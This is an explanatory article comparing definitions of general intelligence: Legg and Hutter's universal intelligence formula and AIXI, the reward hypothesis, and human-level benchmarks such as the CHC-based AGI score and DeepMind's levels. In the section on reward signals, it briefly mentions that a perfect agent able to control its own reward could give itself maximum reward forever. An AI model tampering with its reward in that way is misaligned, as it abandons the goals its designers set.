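# General intelligence: competence at any goal, or human-level ability?

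## What the word "general" can mean

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problem, rather than skill at one kind. Psychologists have used the phrase for more than a century, mostly to compare people with one another. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted it around 2000 to describe the machines they hoped to build.

People today use "general intelligence" to mean at least two things. Some mean *universal competence*, the ability to achieve any goal in any environment. Others mean *human-level ability*, performance that matches a stated group of humans on a stated set of tasks. Universal competence would include everything humans can do, but a machine could match people at all their usual work and still fail at goals that no person has ever achieved.

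### Agents, environments and goals

Much of the debate uses a small vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the version that most later writers cite or dispute. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. Its *environment* is everything it acts on and receives observations from, including whatever determines whether it has succeeded. A *goal* is the outcome that counts as success, and a *task* is a goal plus the environment in which the agent pursues it.

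They illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. The environment is everything that tosses the coins and pays out. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a capable player will eventually notice and change the guess. The description applies equally to a human player and a machine.

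Legg and Hutter count the payout as part of the environment, so changing the goal also changes the environment. If the player were paid for wrong guesses, the environment would be different in their sense, even though the coins had not changed.

An agent needs some way to find out what its goal is. If a designer builds the goal in, the agent has only that one. People can tell each other what the goal is, but this takes language, so it wouldn't work with a cat. Legg and Hutter use reward instead, as animal trainers do. A dog that learns to roll over for a biscuit has one fixed goal in a narrow sense, getting biscuits, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever trick the trainer rewards.

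A *discretionary goal* is one that someone picks at will and gives to a system, unlike a goal the system has by nature, such as satisfying hunger. A person told to prove a theorem, bake bread or lose at chess will usually understand the request and make some progress. Chess players normally want to win, but anyone who knows the game can try to lose. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this openness to assigned goals as the mark of human generality: given almost any specification of a goal, people can very often steer events closer to it.

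Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The philosophers Jebari and Lundborg took this to mean the agent's own goals, and inferred that an agent with very specialised desires could be superintelligent with regard to those desires without being general. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* corrects this reading. Legg and Hutter wrote "achieve goals", not "achieve its goals", so under their definition even complete success at one specialised set of goals is not enough for high intelligence.

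### Range and level

*Range* is how many kinds of task a system can do, and *level* is how well it does them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) illustrates the difference with two examples. A pocket calculator has a superhuman level but a narrow range, because it beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, had a wide range but a low level, because they could attempt an open-ended variety of requests but were barely articulate.

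A 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turns the distinction into a grid, with performance on one axis and generality on the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that the grid places AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, under "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

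In practice, the two measures partly depend on each other. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris's team defining generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold of performance. When the threshold is higher, the same system has a smaller range. Someone who can order dinner in six languages but argue a court case in only one has a range of six languages or one, depending on the threshold. A claim that a system is "general" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how well the system has to perform.

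### Doing and learning

It is also unclear whether a general system must already have an ability or only be able to acquire it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns and adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. They think the answer depends on how much time is allowed. If an agent has to perform at once, the test largely measures experience. If it has forever, trying vast numbers of solutions at random might eventually work, and that takes little intelligence. They want to capture something between these extremes, which is learning as fast as the problem allows.

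Most standard intelligence tests do not measure this directly. They are static: they present one-off problems and score the answers. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person adapts. Dynamic tests remain uncommon because they cost more and leave more room for examiner bias.

Chess shows why the difference matters more for machines than for people. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that high skill in a human is good evidence of a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities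 that would also have helped them learn many other things. The inference fails for a machine, because its makers can give it the skill by programming in their own knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system starts with and how much experience it gets.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide along the same line. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them first by whether the machine must *do* tasks or *learn* to do them, and then by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. This gives eight possible meanings, each of which leaves open how well the machine must perform.

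### From the g factor to AGI

The word "general" came into the study of intelligence through a statistical finding. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. To explain this, he proposed a single underlying quantity, *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores across a battery of tests. This *g factor* is among the most reproducible results in psychology.

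Krakauer points out that the "general" in the general factor, or *g*, refers only to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. A population whose members could do only four things would still show a strong *g* factor if those who were better at one were also better at the other three. Psychologists also disagree about what produces the correlations. Spearman suspected a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson answered in 1916 that tests which draw on overlapping sets of mental processes would correlate even without a single capacity behind them. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a supposed cause inside the head, so one can accept the first and still doubt the second.

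*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) describes how a notion of intelligence made for ranking humans came to cover other animals and, later, machines. Part of this extension is straightforward, since there is evidence of a g factor among mice as well. But ranking mice against each other differs from comparing mice with humans, which requires comparing *species-typical ability*, the set of abilities that normal members of a species develop, with that species' strengths and gaps. A g factor within each species does not show which species has the wider range of abilities. The tests can also mislead. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. An examiner who relies on sight may therefore underrate them.

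The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s wanted machines with broad, humanlike intelligence, but by the 1990s the field's successes were narrow programs like Deep Blue. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers frustrated by this change used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to call the field back to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's research.

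Ben Goertzel describes the origin of the name in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later wrote with Hutter, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor but had a reservation about "general", because he thought no real intelligence would ever be totally general. Some years later, he learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

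*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes two early definitions of AGI that differ over whether to compare systems with humans. Gubrud wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book makes no such comparison. It describes systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve new ones that they did not know about when they were created.

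Goertzel has kept to that second line of thought. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser in September 2026, the month OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. He and the other pioneers expected machines to pass the human level one day because they saw no reason to think humans were the pinnacle of intelligence. But usage has drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains in Musser's article that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

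### The main positions

Legg and Hutter take the widest view, in which general intelligence is universal competence. Their formal measure rates an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, and it gives humans no special place.

Others measure generality against human ability. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, list ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

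**Some researchers deny that general intelligence exists.** The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She thinks different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, hold that humans are specialists who feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

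Generality can be a matter of degree. Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum, always relative to some scope of tasks, so one system can be more general than another without either being general in an absolute sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise replace the choice between "narrow" and "general" with graded levels. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) applies the idea to humans, who appear to be more general than other animals but are unlikely to be as general as possible.

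On a biological view, the first question is whose goals an intelligence serves. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains about seventy definitions, including Anne Anastasi's, which refers to the abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture", and Kevin Warwick's, which refers to the mental ability to sustain successful life. Bruiger goes further and says that intelligence, biologically, is the ability to survive. He holds that it belongs primarily to *autopoietic systems*, such as living cells, whose main product is their own continued existence. On his account, a machine that pursues only the goals people give it has no intelligence of its own and displays the intelligence of its makers.

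## Universal competence as a definition

Legg and Hutter wanted one definition of intelligence that would cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it only compares a person with a group of other people. Some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and each new generation would move the average, so a machine's score could fall even though the machine had not changed. They concluded that machine intelligence needs to be measured on an absolute scale.

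The content of existing tests is also a problem. Remembering digits and doing sums, which once seemed like hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer. A set of small programs, each written for one kind of IQ test question, might earn a respectable score and be useless for anything else. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, so it may have to fake typing errors and pretend to be bad at arithmetic. Judges in one such contest took a human for a machine because they thought no person could know so much about Shakespeare. Biology doesn't provide a neutral measure either. Legg and Hutter point out that if intelligence meant leaving many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

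Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without reference to any species, sense organ or mental faculty. A well-known statement signed by 52 experts instead describes intelligence through abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent that cannot plan will do badly wherever planning matters, so planning counts even though the definition doesn't mention it. An ability that no human has would also count if it helped an agent succeed.

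Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to an agent's inner workings. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that if such a machine succeeded across a huge range of problems, it would be intelligent by their definition. They also give no extra credit for using a small brain or little computing power. They say a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would be exactly as intelligent as a person. For them, consciousness and understanding count only if they affect the agent's performance. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires understanding, however well the agent performs, will reject the definition.

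### Building the formula

In the formal version, an agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the environment gives the agent an observation, *o*, and a reward, *r*, between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action, *a*. This produces a history, o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ and so on. An agent, written π, is any rule that uses the history so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. An environment, written μ, is any rule that does the same for each possible next observation and reward.

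The definition next needs a measure of success in one environment. Total reward, the obvious choice, depends on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on.

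The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then someone has to choose the rate, and every rate limits how far ahead planning is useful. If each reward is worth 95 percent as much as the same reward one cycle earlier, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the value of early success depends on how each environment distributes its rewards over time. The value of agent π in environment μ, V(π, μ), is the agent's expected total reward there, from 0 to 1.

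They then make the set of environments, E, as large as they reasonably can, including every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A series of coin tosses qualifies, since a computer can calculate the odds even though it cannot predict the results. They know of no physical law that falls outside this limit. Without this limit, most environments would be infinitely complex and would contain little structure for an agent to learn.

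The set is still infinite, so the environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58, which a test would mark wrong. The unequal weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to the measure, since the theorem concerns uniform averages over all possible problems.

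They measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A long random string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The exact lengths depend somewhat on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. For an environment μ, K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes how the environment behaves.

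Each environment gets the weight 2^−K(μ), so every additional bit of complexity halves the weight, and ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. An agent's *universal intelligence*, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum of its weighted values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity, K, is high, so its weight is low, yet every agent succeeds in it. They weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to explanations of how a world works, and an agent has to form such explanations before it can know which parts of the world affect its reward.

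### One signal for any goal

The formula has no separate symbol for a goal because the payout is part of the environment, as in the coin game. E contains every combination of a world and a payout rule that a computer could calculate, so the sum covers goals as well as worlds. One environment is chess with a reward for winning, another is chess with a reward for losing, and a third might be chess with a reward for keeping both bishops until the end. A person can give an agent a goal of their choice by choosing a payout rule, without rebuilding the agent.

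Because of this flexibility, the agent has to work out the goal from its rewards, so a low score may mean that it never identified the goal.

It is also odd to say that the world gives rewards. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, Legg and Hutter (2006) concede that a particular agent's reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, and not part of the universe itself. A more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that watches the environment and rewards the agent. They fold the goal system into the environment for simplicity. They keep it outside the agent's control because a perfect agent could otherwise give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

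In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that any definite goal makes an intelligence partial, and that a "universal goal" would be absurd because whatever an agent did to serve one part of it would harm another. The second argument does not apply to Legg and Hutter's formula. Each environment sets its own goal and the agent's results there count separately, so the agent never has to pursue all goals at once. Weinbaum and Veitas's other objection is harder to answer. They think general intelligence begins with forming or identifying the problems to be solved, but the formula applies only once someone has posed a problem. Legg and Hutter would reply that intelligence without any goal has no observable effects. This explains why they leave out problem finding, but does not show that it takes no intelligence.

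### Goals that are hard to write as rewards

A reward signal can express any goal only if every goal is equivalent to maximizing some reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this assumption the *reward hypothesis*. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that it fails for the simplest kind of reward, a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and what the agent does in it.

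The proof involves Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who maximises reward. Alice sorts Bob's possible policies (his rules for what to do in each situation) into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She then looks for a reward that makes all the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Suppose Bob moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and Alice wants him to press a different colour in each room. He can press red in the first and blue in the second, or the reverse, so both policies must earn the most reward. Red and blue are then both best choices in each room, so Bob can earn just as much by pressing red in both, which Alice wanted to rule out. Another such task is "always move in the same direction", for someone walking on a grid.

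Abel and colleagues found tasks with no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tested. They drew 200 random tasks at a time for small environments, most with four situations and three actions. The share of tasks with a suitable reward tended to fall as the acceptable policies became less alike. A suitable reward is much easier to find when only one policy is acceptable. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 paper, shows that a designer can give a reward of +1 each time the agent does what that policy prescribes and −1 each time it does not.

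Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning from them becomes hard. Legg and Hutter's environments allow such rewards, since μ depends on the whole history. Alice can then reward Bob whenever he presses a different colour from his last one, which solves the two-room problem. One of Legg and Hutter's sample environments is almost the same, rewarding an agent for alternating between "up" and "down".

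Often a little memory is enough. A *reward machine* records which steps the agent has completed. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent receives a reward of 1 for taking gold to a marketplace, 1.1 for taking platinum, and nothing if it does the steps in the wrong order.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out how far this goes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and ask whether the preferences satisfy four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s:

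- For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Preferences do not run in circles.
- If someone prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of a third option into both leaves that preference unchanged.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

When all four hold, one can give every history a number, its utility, so that better gambles have higher expected utility. The reward for each step is then the change in utility at that step. If utility goes from 0 to 3, then to 2, then to 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. Legg and Hutter do not allow negative rewards, but for a task that ends, one could rescale the utility to lie between 0 and 1 and have the environment give it all as a single reward at the end. In general, calculating the rewards requires remembering the entire history.

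Goals that break the conditions remain a problem. Suppose a delivery firm wants as much profit as possible while keeping its expected fuel use to at most 10 litres a day. Route A earns 50 euros and uses 8 litres. Route B earns 80 euros but uses 12 litres, so the firm chooses A. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the van goes out, expected fuel use drops to 4 litres for A and 6 for B. Both are now within the limit, so the firm switches to B. This reversal violates the third condition. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits of this kind can violate that condition.

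Some people also hold that certain values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be ranked against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward rules this out. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list eleven ways of stating goals and rate eight as able to express more than a Markov reward can.

Dropping rewards does not remove every difficulty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the theory to agents that care directly about whole histories. It proves that a best policy exists for a broad class of such goals, but there is often none when a goal depends on something that no finite stretch of history can settle, such as whether an event will keep recurring forever. A reward signal can therefore represent a very wide range of goals, including most tasks a person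 would ordinarily set, but the claim that it can represent any goal is too strong.

### A small worked example

An example with three environments, whose complexities are 2, 4 and 6 bits, shows how the weights work. It compares a specialist, which is perfect in the most complex environment and useless in the other two, with a generalist that is moderately good in all three.

| Complexity K | Weight 2^−K | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
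|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 bits | 0.015625 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **about 0.016** | **about 0.184** |

The generalist's total is 0.15 + 0.03125 + 0.003125, almost twelve times the specialist's, even though it never scores above 0.6. Legg and Hutter want this result because the specialist resembles a chess computer.

The same weights can also favour a specialist. An agent that is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the other two would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. The formula doesn't reward breadth itself. In the full version, an agent needs breadth for a high score only because no single environment has most of the weight. How the weight is spread depends partly on the reference machine.

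### From random actions to AIXI

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, but Legg and Hutter argue for a ranking of some simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest. It gets some reward in environments that give reward for any action, but it never exploits a pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low. Chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else.

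A very simple learning agent scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure than either Deep Blue or an agent that acts at random. It keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. When it meets a familiar observation, it picks the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This agent could never play decent chess, but it can exploit basic regularities in a vast number of environments. Legg and Hutter do not work out whether Deep Blue would score higher than the random agent.

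They then improve the learner in stages. The basic version does not connect its current action with the previous one, so it cannot learn to alternate between "up" and "down". A version that remembers the last two cycles can learn this. Both versions fail on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle and climbing gives none until the agent slides down one cycle later. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb, so it scores higher still.

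No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before he and Legg wrote down the formula. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, and its initial degree of belief in each is the weight 2^−K. As observations come in, it drops the environments they contradict and shifts belief towards those that predicted them well. In the three-environment example, if the first observation ruled out the simplest environment and fitted the other two equally well, AIXI would give them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, because their weights are in the ratio four to one. It then considers every possible continuation and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy for a weighted mixture of all the environments. This policy gets the highest possible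 score because the formula uses the same weights.

No one can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every input. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces some data would require knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Even if K were known, going through every possible future would take an impossible amount of computing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report that programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. Possible substitutes for K count a program's running time as well as its length, which makes them computable.

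Humans have no definite place in this order. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. They suggest people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and say only experiments could settle the question.

### A high score and success at every goal

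Universal intelligence is a weighted average of results, so an agent can score highly and still fail completely at some goals. In the three-environment example, an agent that is perfect in the two simpler environments and useless in the third scores 95 percent of the maximum. Under the full formula, an agent could fail at any number of very complex goals with almost no effect on its score.

Even AIXI can fail where a worse agent succeeds. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty 10-dollar notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note and each "no" loses it, so a sensible player soon says "yes" every time. The player cannot know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A player who failed to notice the pattern might say "no" in that round and live. Legg and Hutter argue that the sensible player still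 made the more intelligent choice, given what anyone could have known. More generally, Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward under the chosen weights. On a fixed set of tests, a more specialised program may well beat it.

Universal intelligence therefore ranks agents by degree and sets no threshold at which an agent becomes "general". *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, does not use the score to set one either. It keeps the measure in the background, as a continuum with AIXI at the far end, and defines AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks.

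## Human-level ability as a definition

Like Genewein and colleagues, many others define AGI by comparison with people. Part of the appeal is that researchers can give people and a machine the same test and compare the results, whereas they cannot calculate an agent's universal intelligence. Psychologists have spent more than a century writing such tests and recording how people do on them.

Humans are also the only example of general intelligence on which nearly everyone agrees, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from this point. A definition should get the clear cases right before anyone relies on it for doubtful ones. A human standard does this, because an ordinary adult qualifies and a pocket calculator doesn't. Universal intelligence may do worse, since Legg and Hutter themselves suspected that people might not score much higher on it than some machine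 learning algorithms.

Human-level ability also matters in practice, because a machine that could do all the mental work people do could take over jobs that now need a person. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They add that researchers have yet to show how much each faculty matters outside the laboratory.

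### Ten abilities, one score

Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility corresponds to the range of the AI's abilities, and proficiency to their level.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists built the theory by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. It puts the g factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues turn the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 percent each, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, so even a machine that is brilliant at mathematics can score only 10 percent for it.

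Each domain is divided further. Within on-the-spot reasoning, induction counts for 4 percent, deduction and working out what other people know count for 2 percent each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules count for 1 percent each. In one question about what other people know, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps and walks to the cashier. The system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

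In October 2025, they reported these scores for two OpenAI models:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit will not solve | 0% | 7% |
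| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
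| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for memory storage, so neither could reliably perform tasks such as summarising the ending of a novel that a user had shown it the day before. Newer models have since replaced both. As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gave no scores for other models. Anyone can still apply the test by hand, because it is a list of tasks and not a fixed set of questions.

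Burnell and colleagues object that existing tests, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. This may matter because many well-educated adults would miss at least one of the sample questions on the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. A score of 100 percent may therefore describe an idealized graduate.

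### What an average hides

The total is an average of the ten domain scores, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates how general a system is. Suppose a system scores 100 percent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is 90 percent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

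GPT-5's real scores have the same problem. Their geometric mean is 0 because GPT-5 scored 0 on long-term memory storage. If that score rose to 30 percent of the human standard, the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60 percent, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54 percent.

Fourati combines lenient and strict ways of averaging, using a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

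Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is harsher still. Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent. (He worked from slightly different figures, which gave GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58.)

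The exact scores depend on what value replaces a zero. Fourati uses a millionth of a full score, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole geometric mean zero. In the nine-and-one example, this raises the mean from 0 to 25 percent. Using a thousandth instead would give the same system 50 percent.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities, because a longer list of narrow abilities gives any system more chances to score zero. Fourati applies the same method inside each domain and finds that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 percent to 19 percent, largely because the model scored zero on adaptation, which counts for 1 percent of the whole test.

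Some people would also fail the strict test. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth might score 0 for auditory processing and 100 for everything else, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Fourati's argument is based on the idea that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. This is convincing for memory, which nearly every long task requires, but much less so for hearing. How much a gap matters depends on what else relies on the missing ability, and no averaging formula can determine that.

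Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of people in the human sample that a system outperforms on each faculty, without combining these results into a total. This keeps the gaps visible, but someone still has to decide which profiles count as general.

### Skilled adults and paid work

Google DeepMind's grid of range and level uses a different human comparison. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) measures percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, with a "Superhuman" level above that.

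To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It has to show that it can do the tasks, but it doesn't have to be deployed or have a robot body. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the day as "Emerging AGI". They were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at mathematics or factual accuracy.

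The scheme does not define "most", and Morris and colleagues accept that firm ratings would need a standard set of tasks. It also has only two categories for range, "narrow" and "general", while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the focus on performance and the use of economic value as an existing measure. But they note that some tasks people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no clear price. A machine might also be able to do a job but never be used for it, for legal or social reasons.

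The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve. People once earned a living by doing calculations by hand, but that work lost its value when machines could do it cheaply. When machines succeed at a task, it can therefore drop off the list used to judge them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economic value, saying they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". OpenAI itself now gives the term less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which describes a new set of principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

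### The argument that AGI is already here

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, and Leon Bergen works on linguistics. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do.

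They then remove demands that they consider unfair. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, lists four things that general intelligence does not require on their account:

- Perfection, since even experts make mistakes.
- Mastery of every subject, since no individual has it.
- A humanlike way of working, since the brain is only one possible design.
- Superintelligence, since people don't have that either.

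They do require breadth and depth of ability, and use clear cases to judge how much is enough. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes them defining depth as "strong performance within those domains, not merely superficial engagement".

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They do not think general intelligence requires the third, because very few people ever reach it.

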